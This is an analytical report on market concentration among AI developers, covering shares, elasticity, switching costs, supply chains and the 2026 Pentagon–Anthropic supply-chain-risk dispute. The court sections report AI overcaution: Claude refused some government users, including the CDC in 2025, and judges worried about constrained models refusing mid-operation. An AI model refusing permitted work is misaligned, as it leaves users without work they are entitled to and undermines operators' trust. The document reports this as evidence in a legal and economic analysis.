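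Downloads measure a part of the industry that sales figures mostly miss. Longpre and colleagues studied 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. For many comparisons, they excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody is really using. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022. Concentration then fell as volunteers and individual users released their own models, many for making images, but began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14 percent of downloads in the last year of the data.

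The group with the most downloads that year, lmstudio-community, is known for repackaging models rather than training them. It converts other developers' models into smaller formats that run on ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues consider it equally valid to credit such a download to the repackager or to the original developer, but the choice can change who appears to lead. Downloads are also a limited measure of size because they exclude any company that publishes no weights, however much it sells, and count a hobbyist's download the same as one by a business serving millions of people.

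### What counts as the market

Even with exact sales figures, calculating a developer's market share requires a total for the whole market. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares several published estimates of the "AI market" in 2025. Menlo counted $37 billion of US business spending on generative AI, the research firm IDC counted $307 billion of AI solutions, and Gartner forecast $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. A developer with $10 billion of sales would have 27 percent of Menlo's total, 3 percent of IDC's and less than 1 percent of Gartner's. Dubach considers each figure correct for what it covers. The right total depends on which products customers would accept as substitutes, so a market share for coding assistants should not count spending on data centres.

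Counting countries instead of companies changes the result too. Akimitsu used records from the research organisation Epoch AI, which listed 164 frontier models released in 2025. Grouped by the organisation that released them, they give an HHI of around 490. But Chinese organisations released 79 of the models and American ones released 68, so grouping the same models by country gives at least 4,000. Someone worried about dependence on one company and someone worried about dependence on one country could cite the same data for opposite conclusions. (Both figures count each release once, whether or not anyone used the model.)

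### Concentration and market power

Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices profitably above costs. In the 1950s and 1960s, many economists inferred it from concentration, reasoning that firms with few rivals can charge more. According to Akimitsu, Steven Berry and colleagues warned against reviving this inference in 2019, and Carl Shapiro and Chad Syverson raised related objections the same year.

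Syverson objects that concentration and market power can move in opposite directions. For example, three suppliers might each have a third of the market, an HHI of 3,333, and customers who rarely switch. If switching becomes easy, many customers will move to the supplier with the lowest costs. Its share might grow to 60 percent while its rivals' shares shrink to 20 percent each, which raises the HHI to 4,400. Yet every supplier now has less room to raise its price, because its customers can leave. Anthropic's growth from 40 to 55 percent of API spending in Menlo's figures could be a case of this, or it could mean that customers are becoming locked in, and the share alone is not enough to tell which.

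Shapiro adds that a national figure may not correspond to any market in which customers choose. Akimitsu cites research by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. This can happen when a chain opens branches across the country, because its national share grows while towns that had one shop now have two. Similarly, a developer could raise its share of all AI spending by entering a legal or medical software market where a single specialist used to have every customer, even though that market would become less concentrated.

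A large market share is still a sensible place to start looking for dominance, because a firm with only 5 percent of a properly defined market can rarely ignore its rivals. Shapiro advises finding out why concentration rose, one market at a time.

Prices give more direct evidence of market power. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. Du argues that OpenAI's price must have reflected market power and not cost. The price gap doesn't prove this, because DeepSeek may have had lower costs or sold at a loss. But OpenAI could still charge $10 for its next reasoning model, o3, a few months after R1 appeared. Some customers were evidently willing to pay about 18 times DeepSeek's price, either because o3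 was better or because they did not want to change supplier.

A leading firm can also have very little power over prices. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found that OpenAI had a significant lead in users and revenue in November 2024, but that many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the variable costs of running their models. These low prices might not last. Korinek and Vipra argue that developers have large economies of scale and scope, meaning that costs per customer fall as a developer serves more people and adds more uses. They worry that this could tip the market toward a few firms. A developer that expects this has a motive to accept thin margins now to be one of those few.

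### How long a lead lasts

A large market share is less worrying if a different company has it every year. The market changed quickly between drafts of Korinek and Vipra's paper. In the first draft, from September 2023, OpenAI had most of the sales and its GPT-4 had a significant technological lead. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on the leaderboard now called Arena. OpenAI was still first, but it led Google by only 37 points, enough to win about 55 percent of comparisons. Elon Musk's xAI was third, with a model released 17 months after the company was founded. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

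First place on the leaderboard had also changed hands several times. Anthropic held it briefly in March 2024, and Google took it in August. OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after losing the top position, which suggests that it sometimes had a better model nearly ready. A ranking of released models may therefore show a developer level with its rivals when its unreleased models are far ahead.

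The share of businesses paying each developer has also changed quickly. In October 2025, 35.8 percent of businesses on Ramp paid OpenAI and 14.3 percent paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. By April 2026, Anthropic led by 34.4 percent to 32.3, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Exactly when Anthropic took the lead is uncertain, because Ramp revised its method in June. The revised figures for May were 41 percent for Anthropic, up 2.5 points from April, and 39.5 percent for OpenAI, down 0.1. These changes imply that, under the revised method, OpenAI still led in April by 39.6 percent to 38.5.

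Menlo's annual reports, the 2024 edition of which Willison (2024) quotes, show a similar reversal over a longer period:

| Share of enterprise use or spending, in percent | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 | 34 | 27 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 24 | 40 | 55 |
| Both together | 62 | 58 | 67 | 86 |

The series may not be fully consistent, since the 2024 report gave shares of the enterprise market and the later figures are for API spending. Still, OpenAI's share went from four times Anthropic's to little more than half of it in three years. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early leader automatically keeps its position. The bottom row is less reassuring, because two companies can overtake each other while everyone else loses ground. A change of leader is therefore better evidence that no single firm dominates than that the market remains open to newcomers.

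### Chips and cloud computing

Akimitsu's index values for the developers' suppliers are highest in chip production:

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Model use on OpenRouter | 19% (one firm) | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor | About 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
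| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, also makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A different measure of model use would narrow the gap between the top and bottom of the table, since Menlo's API figures imply a concentration index close to that for memory. Packaging and lithography would still be far more concentrated.

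Lithography scores 10,000, the maximum, because Akimitsu defined the market as extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Defining a market for Claude models would give Anthropic the same score. However, a company that loses Claude can buy a rival's model the same day, though it may have to rebuild some software. A manufacturer that loses access to ASML's machines has no other supplier for that step. Akimitsu argues that a high index is informative in cases like ASML's, where customers have no alternatives outside the defined market.

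The shares at the bottom of the table show where one developer's dominance could come from, but they are not evidence that one developer dominates the others, because none of these companies is a frontier developer. Economists call it "foreclosure" when a firm uses its control of a scarce input to keep that input from its rivals. If one developer bought most of TSMC's packaging capacity for several years, its competitors might be unable to get enough chips however good their models were, and the problem would appear in their market shares only later. Even Google, which designs its own AI chips, depends on TSMC to make them.

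## What customers do when prices or access change

A developer with half the market may be dominant or merely popular, and customers will react differently in each case when it raises prices or closes accounts. The developer has little power over customers who quickly move to a rival, but a lot over those who pay more or have to stop work.

### Elasticity, margins and multihoming

Own-price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount customers buy divided by the percentage change in the product's price. It is normally negative, but economists often drop the minus sign. A price rise then reduces the seller's revenue if elasticity is above 1 and increases it if elasticity is below 1.

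Suppose a developer sells 100 million tokens at $10 per million, and each additional million costs it $4 to produce (its marginal cost). It earns $600 before fixed costs. It then raises the price by 10 percent, to $11. If customers cut their purchases to 80 million tokens, the elasticity is 2 and earnings fall to $560. If they still buy 95 million, the elasticity is 0.5 and earnings rise to $665.

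The Lerner index measures how far a price is above marginal cost:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

At the original price of $10 the index is 0.6. It is zero when price equals marginal cost and approaches 1 as the margin grows. For a firm that sets its price to maximise current profit, the index equals 1 divided by the elasticity, so an outsider who knows the elasticity can work out the margin without seeing the firm's costs. This calculation is wrong if the firm is keeping its price low to win customers. A high elasticity doesn't prove that a firm lacks power, because a powerful firm may already have raised its price to the point where customers start to leave.

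Multihoming means using several suppliers of the same service at once. A company that already uses two developers can move work between them faster than one that has to find, approve and test a new supplier. But a second supplier is useful as a backup only if it can do the same work as the first.

### Studies of demand for language models

Much of the research on demand uses data from OpenRouter. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use of 249 models there from January to April 2025 and studied the release of three new ones. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta showed no obvious change. Use of rival models did not clearly fall when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million tokens against $1.25 and scored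 lower on a coding benchmark. Fradkin concludes that customers see the models as different products, which would let a developer charge more than its rivals and keep its customers.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Daily use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens during the study, so a model could have lost many customers to a new release and replaced them with newcomers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was initially free but had usage limits, so its early popularity is weak evidence of how customers respond to price. Fradkin also could not estimate a price elasticity, because that requires the same model's price to change.

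Fradkin found multihoming, meaning the use of several developers' models, in four popular apps, including the coding tools Cline and Roo Code. This does not prove that individual users multihome, because each Cline user might pick one model and never switch.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) added data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They estimated short-run price elasticities just above 1 but called the estimates preliminary. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 10 percent price cut would raise spending by only about 1 percent.

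If a single developer faced an elasticity of 1.1 and was maximising its current profit, its Lerner index would be 0.91, so its marginal cost would be only 9 percent of its price. That margin is hard to reconcile with Korinek and Vipra's account of prices that barely covered running costs in 2024. One possible explanation is that customers respond more to a price change over a year than over a week, because they need time to rewrite and test their software. A developer that expects this would charge less than the short-run elasticity suggests.

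*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic because businesses pay high prices for critical tasks, even though hobbyists look for cheap models. But a costly model may be popular because it is better, so comparing it with a cheap one does not show how many customers its developer would lose by raising the price.

The price gap between closed and open-weight models raises the same problem. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of equal measured intelligence. Yet open models' share of tokens stayed below 30 percent, according to a passage from the paper that whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*.

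*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites similar figures for May to September 2025, when closed models had about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open ones. On those figures, closed models received about 97 percent of the money. The paper attributes the premium to reliability, integration and switching costs. It also puts open models at about 90 percent of closed models' performance, so some customers may have been paying for the difference. New customers have nothing to move, so if they pay the same premium, switching costs are probably not the main reason for it.

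Activity on OpenRouter shifted quickly away from closed models. Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models alone had about 66 percent of activity there by July 2026, though some of this change may have come from new users who cared more about price. Use of a single closed developer's models can fall just as quickly. The venture investor Tunguz reports that weekly use of xAI's models on OpenRouter fell from nearly 6 trillion tokens in late 2025 to 0.6 trillion by April 2026, and attributes the fall to competition from Chinese and American developers.

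A 2026 follow-up by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, estimates that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Customers used part of this saving to buy better models. The token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Customers who keep upgrading are willing to change models, but only a few developers can supply them if they always want one near the frontier. Some of the researchers work for companies with a stake in this market. Sida Peng, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, is at Microsoft, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) lists Fradkin as a principal economist at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic.

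### Two price rises

Bratton's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* reports that Anthropic's move to usage-based pricing caused a surge in its customers' costs, yet Claude Code was keeping its lead. Market power could explain this, but so could customers still thinking Claude Code was worth the money. Many of these companies had adopted it only between late 2025 and early 2026, often in place of GitHub Copilot or Cursor, so they had recently shown that they could change tools.

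OpenAI's price rise in late November 2026 came closer to a clean experiment, because it changed the cost of using a model without changing the model. According to Malik's *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage*, OpenAI said it had mistakenly undercharged subscribers' allowances for GPT-6.2. After the correction, subscribers reached their limits 40 percent faster on the Astra version and 25 percent faster on Sol. An Astra user's allowance therefore covered about 29 percent less work than the week before. Cancellations over the next few months would be a useful measure of how much subscribers cared, but they would understate the effect of a permanent price rise, because the discount had lasted barely a week and OpenAI compensated subscribers with an extra allowance reset.

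### How many suppliers companies use

Large companies commonly buy from several developers. a16z surveyed 100 technology chiefs at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Eighty-one percent said their companies used three or more model families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. But more than half of the companies' spending on models went to OpenAI, in which a16z has invested. Demirer and colleagues similarly found that more firms were using several models but that most still concentrated on one. They interpret the use of several models as experimentation. A firm that tries several models but runs its business on one may be almost as dependent on that model's developer as a firm that has only bought one.

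Receipts can also give a misleading picture of multihoming. The data company YipitData found that 37.4 percent of its panel's paying Cursor users also paid Anthropic directly between September 2025 and February 2026. These users paid two suppliers, but some may have used Claude through both, since Cursor offers Anthropic's models. In the same panel, only 5.1 percent of Anthropic's paying users also paid Cursor. YipitData warns that these percentages do not measure dependence.

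### Why agents may be harder to leave

Changing the model behind a simple program can be as easy as editing the model's name in the code. An agent that works through several steps also needs software to control what runs when, which files and tools each agent may use, and what happens if a step fails. Companies call this software the control plane. If a developer supplies it, a customer who leaves may have to rebuild the permissions, reconnect the tools and test everything again.

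Small differences between models also matter more in long tasks. If a model gets each of ten steps right 99 percent of the time, and any error ruins the task, it will complete about 90 percent of its tasks. At 97 percent per step, it will complete about 74 percent. A company therefore has good reason to test a replacement carefully, even if the two models score almost the same on a benchmark.

VentureBeat's August 2026 survey gives some idea of which developers' agent platforms companies rely on. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports that 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's platform had made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 (38 percent) using Anthropic's. Among all 162 companies that named a main platform, 33 percent chose OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic.

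These figures do not establish that OpenAI's customers are locked in, because a company that chooses a main platform may still be able to leave it. The respondents also volunteered, and they came disproportionately from mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. The leader changed between surveys, from Microsoft in the spring to Anthropic in June, Microsoft in July and OpenAI in August, though Marshall notes that the sample also changed.

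Customers are also trying to avoid being locked in to one developer. When VentureBeat asked where the control plane would be by the end of 2026, 33 percent of respondents expected to combine a developer's own system with an outside one, and 26 percent expected a developer to manage the control plane. A company that keeps its permissions and failure rules in outside software has less to rebuild if it changes models. Coding agents may make switching easier still by doing some of the rebuilding.

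### OpenAI and Cursor

A withdrawal of access can serve as a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition without a researcher arranging it. OpenAI came close to creating one in August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. It explained that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms.

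Cursor had alternatives to OpenAI's models, including Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceXAI in July and offered on every plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5 percent of its user traffic, according to Business Today (2026). Truell had an interest in making the loss look small, and a 5 percent average could include some users who relied on OpenAI for almost everything. Those users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices, but IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models would have disappeared from Cursor's managed selection.

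OpenAI did not cut off access in the end. It extended the deadline on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). By then SpaceX had changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. The tool received the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Its users waited longer for new models and faced more than two months of uncertainty, but they never lost the existing models, so the episode doesn't show how fast they could have switched.

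It is also unclear which side gave way. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, but that neither company disclosed the financial terms. If SpaceX accepted restrictions it had previously refused, OpenAI's threat may have worked. But Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI did not want to abandon a popular coding tool while trying to increase its revenue before a stock-market listing. If so, OpenAI needed Cursor's customers as well, which would have made its threat less credible.

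### Retirements and sudden losses

Developers routinely withdraw old models. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 to stop working in its API on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). GPT-5 mini's recommended replacement costs $1 per million input tokens, up from $0.25, and $5 per million output tokens, up from $2, though a cheaper model may be good enough for simple work. Customers have to change models anyway, so moving to a rival takes relatively little extra work. If most of them still choose OpenAI's more expensive replacement, they probably either prefer it or have other ties to OpenAI. Customers who trained their own version of a retiring model will lose that version too, and will probably have the most work to do.

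Sudden losses are a harsher test because customers cannot prepare. Most customers can wait out an outage of a few hours, so it mainly shows which of them had a working backup. A longer loss, such as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days, gives customers time to move. To measure their dependence, an investigator would need to know how much of the model's work stopped, how much moved to rivals and how quickly, and how much came back afterwards. Work that moved within a day and later returned would suggest that customers preferred the model but could manage without it. If the work never returned, those customers may have stayed before the suspension mainly because of switching costs.

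### A map of who supplies whom

Withdrawals are rare, so researchers have also tried to infer dependence from business relationships. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Sarah Cen and colleagues started with 36 model developers and searched Google for reports of their partnerships, investments and other deals, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom from more than 13,000 documents. Removing duplicates and rarely mentioned names left a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed every detail in 45, could not check the sources for four, and found that one had the wrong status.

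The leader depends on how one measures a company's position in the network:

| Company | Ties | PageRank | Organisations within two steps downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.0436 | 1,773 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 0.0437 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.0339 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.0508 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.0409 | 1,598 |

Google has the most ties partly because it works in many layers of the industry, from cloud computing to consumer products. The researchers also counted the ties of DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini as Google's.

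PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages, gives an organisation a high score when other high-scoring organisations point to it. On this map, ties generally point from a supplier or investor to the recipient. Standard PageRank would therefore give OpenAI a high score because important companies supply and fund it, which could be a sign of dependence. Nvidia's scores fit this reading. When the researchers counted only supply relationships, Nvidia fell from second to eighth by PageRank among the fifteen best-connected organisations, even though many of the others rely on its chips.

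Nvidia leads in downstream reach because it supplies cloud companies and developers that have many customers of their own. But its lead over OpenAI is only about 16 percent, and the measure counts a distant, minor customer the same as one that could not operate without Nvidia.

The map also depends on what companies choose to announce and what English-language websites report. About 80 percent of the ties appear in only one document, and confidential contracts are missing. A tie can come from a press release about a small trial or from a contract for a hospital's main computer system. OpenAI's supply of models to Cursor is also a tie, although according to Truell those models handled only 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. To turn the map into a measure of dependence, researchers would need to know how much of each customer's work relies on a tie, whether the customer has tested a substitute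 and how long a replacement would take.

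## Government contracts and military dependence

US agencies publish the supplier, date and value of most of their contracts, so contract records can fill some of the gaps left by press releases. A contract's value is weak evidence of how hard its supplier would be to replace, though people cite large contracts to show that the military cannot do without a particular developer. A better test of dependence came in 2026, when the Pentagon expelled Anthropic while still using the company's models.

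### What contract records leave out

A contract announcement usually gives the ceiling, the most the government may spend. The obligation, the amount it has legally committed to pay, can be far smaller. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million but obligated just under $2 million at the start, about 1 percent of the ceiling. In July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling.

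Measured by contract ceilings, the four developers each had a 25 percent share, for a concentration index of 2,500. If the Pentagon then obligated $60 million to one of them and $20 million, $15 million and $5 million to the others, the largest share would be 60 percent and the index would be 4,250. Anyone measuring a developer's share of government business should therefore use obligations.

Even a complete list of published obligations would miss some of the money, because the Pentagon delays releasing its contract data by 90 days and leaves out classified contracts. For example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that SpaceX had signed a $1.8 billion classified contract in 2021, which a total of the company's public contracts would have missed.

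Agencies also buy software through resellers or as part of another company's product, and the records then list the other company. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national-security work, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner is the data-analysis company Palantir, so some of what the Pentagon paid for Claude probably appears in the records as spending on Palantir.

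Near-free offers make spending an even worse measure of how much agencies use a model. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced several such offers. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 for a year, Google charged 47 cents per agency and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. An agency with 50,000 employees using ChatGPT every day would add only $1 to federal spending on OpenAI. The developers may hope that agencies will come to rely on the models before the price goes up. Renewals at full price will be better evidence of dependence than the number of agencies that accepted the offers.

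The number of bids for a contract is more informative about whether an agency had alternatives than whether the agency invited bids. Agencies sometimes award a sole-source contract, which has no competing bids, because only one supplier can do the work, but they also do so when they are in a hurry or want to extend existing work. A contract that is open to competition can also attract only one bidder, and it still counts as competitive.

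### Measuring military dependence

Three measures would avoid many of these problems:

| Measure | What to count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of obligations | Money committed in a year to each developer's models, including purchases through other companies | Records of subcontracts are patchy and classified spending is secret |
| Models on classified networks | Models approved for each network and, separately, models in regular use there | An approved model may be out of date, or nobody may know how to use it |
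| Time to replace | Days from the decision to remove a model until its last important task runs equally well on another | Usually unknown until a supplier leaves |

Getting an AI system approved for military use takes time. According to the California court's order, Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared its facilities for top-secret work. Its models and the cloud services that run them need further approvals, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it in operations. A start-up might therefore need two years to replace an existing supplier, while Google or Microsoft could do so in months because they already have cleared staff and data centres.

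An agency could learn its replacement time before a crisis by switching off its main model for a day each year, running the same work on a second model and recording what failed. A one-day test would miss problems that build up slowly, but it would show whether the backup works at all.

### Which developers supply the Pentagon

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Later that month the Pentagon announced that it would add xAI's Grok, and in February 2026 it announced that it would add OpenAI's ChatGPT.

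Classified networks had fewer suppliers. Press reports in early 2026 often called Claude the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* makes the narrower claim that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified government networks. Microsoft had announced in 2025 that the US government had authorised its Azure OpenAI service, which runs OpenAI's models, at every classification level. If Claude was the only frontier model the military was using for classified work, a lack of approved alternatives was probably not the reason.

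The Pentagon then quickly signed up more suppliers. xAI and OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified networks in late February. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. It soon added Oracle.

This list overstates the number of independent alternatives. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are on it largely as cloud providers, and Microsoft's main frontier models come from OpenAI. An agreement also does not mean anyone is using the model yet. But Nvidia and Reflection AI develop open-weight models, which they could not withdraw once released.

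### How the dispute with Anthropic began

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the many military uses the policy permitted. The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a security clearance and the $200 million agreement.

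The terms became a problem in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to every developer by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all Pentagon contracts for AI services.

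Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military contracts, or to obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

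The second threat is some evidence of dependence, because a buyer with an equally good substitute has little reason to compel a supplier. It could also have been a bluff. Hegseth never carried it out, and the Pentagon chose to exclude Anthropic instead. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and the California order give the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
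|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company. |
| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. |
| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks the February orders and one of the designations. |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend the other designation. |
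| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic. |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by 2 votes to 1. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing. |

### The arguments in court

The two courts applied different laws. The California case concerned section 3252, a 2010 provision that covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. The Washington case concerned section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" how it works.

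Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Anthropic posed a supply chain risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused government users more than once. The majority considered this manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, quotes the majority as saying it had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble.

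Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review, she read "manipulate" in light of the neighboring words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and would have limited it to subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that openly enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Because that company could "deny" the government access, it too might qualify as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

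The government's practical argument was that commanders need to know a model will work during an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

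Unpredictability is a reason to worry about every developer's model. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Officials had first claimed that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war, but Judge Rita Lin found undisputed evidence that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

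Refusals that Anthropic has trained into a model stay in it after delivery. The known example is weak evidence about military use. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military's version has fewer restrictions and goes through the Pentagon's own tests. These tests would probably catch frequent refusals, but they might miss the kind a commander would fear most, a refusal that occurs only in an unusual situation.

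Both sides also cited a dispute over a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The majority said the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. According to the California order, an unnamed Anthropic executive had talked to a software vendor and questioned Claude's use in the operation. The order records no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that he had no objection. Such a question may still worry commanders if they cannot tell whether the supplier will go on to refuse.

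The larger disagreement was about who should decide. The appeals court majority said that balancing the competing risks is the job of the president and the defence secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued in a statement that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Some of the government's better evidence for this view is a claim by Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions.

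Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in operational decisions. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, swore that the company had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful military decisions, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a term that forbids a use in advance leaves the company out of individual decisions but still stops a commander who wants to use the model that way. A company that must approve exceptions has more power because it can consider each operation separately.

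The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the February orders punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon in public, which violated the First Amendment. She cited Hegseth's attacks on the company's "rhetoric" and the fact that the orders came one day after Amodei's public refusal. The D.C. Circuit's majority noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and acted only when the company refused a contract term. Both explanations could be partly right. The Pentagon may have wanted another supplier because of the refusal, and tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers too because of the publicity.

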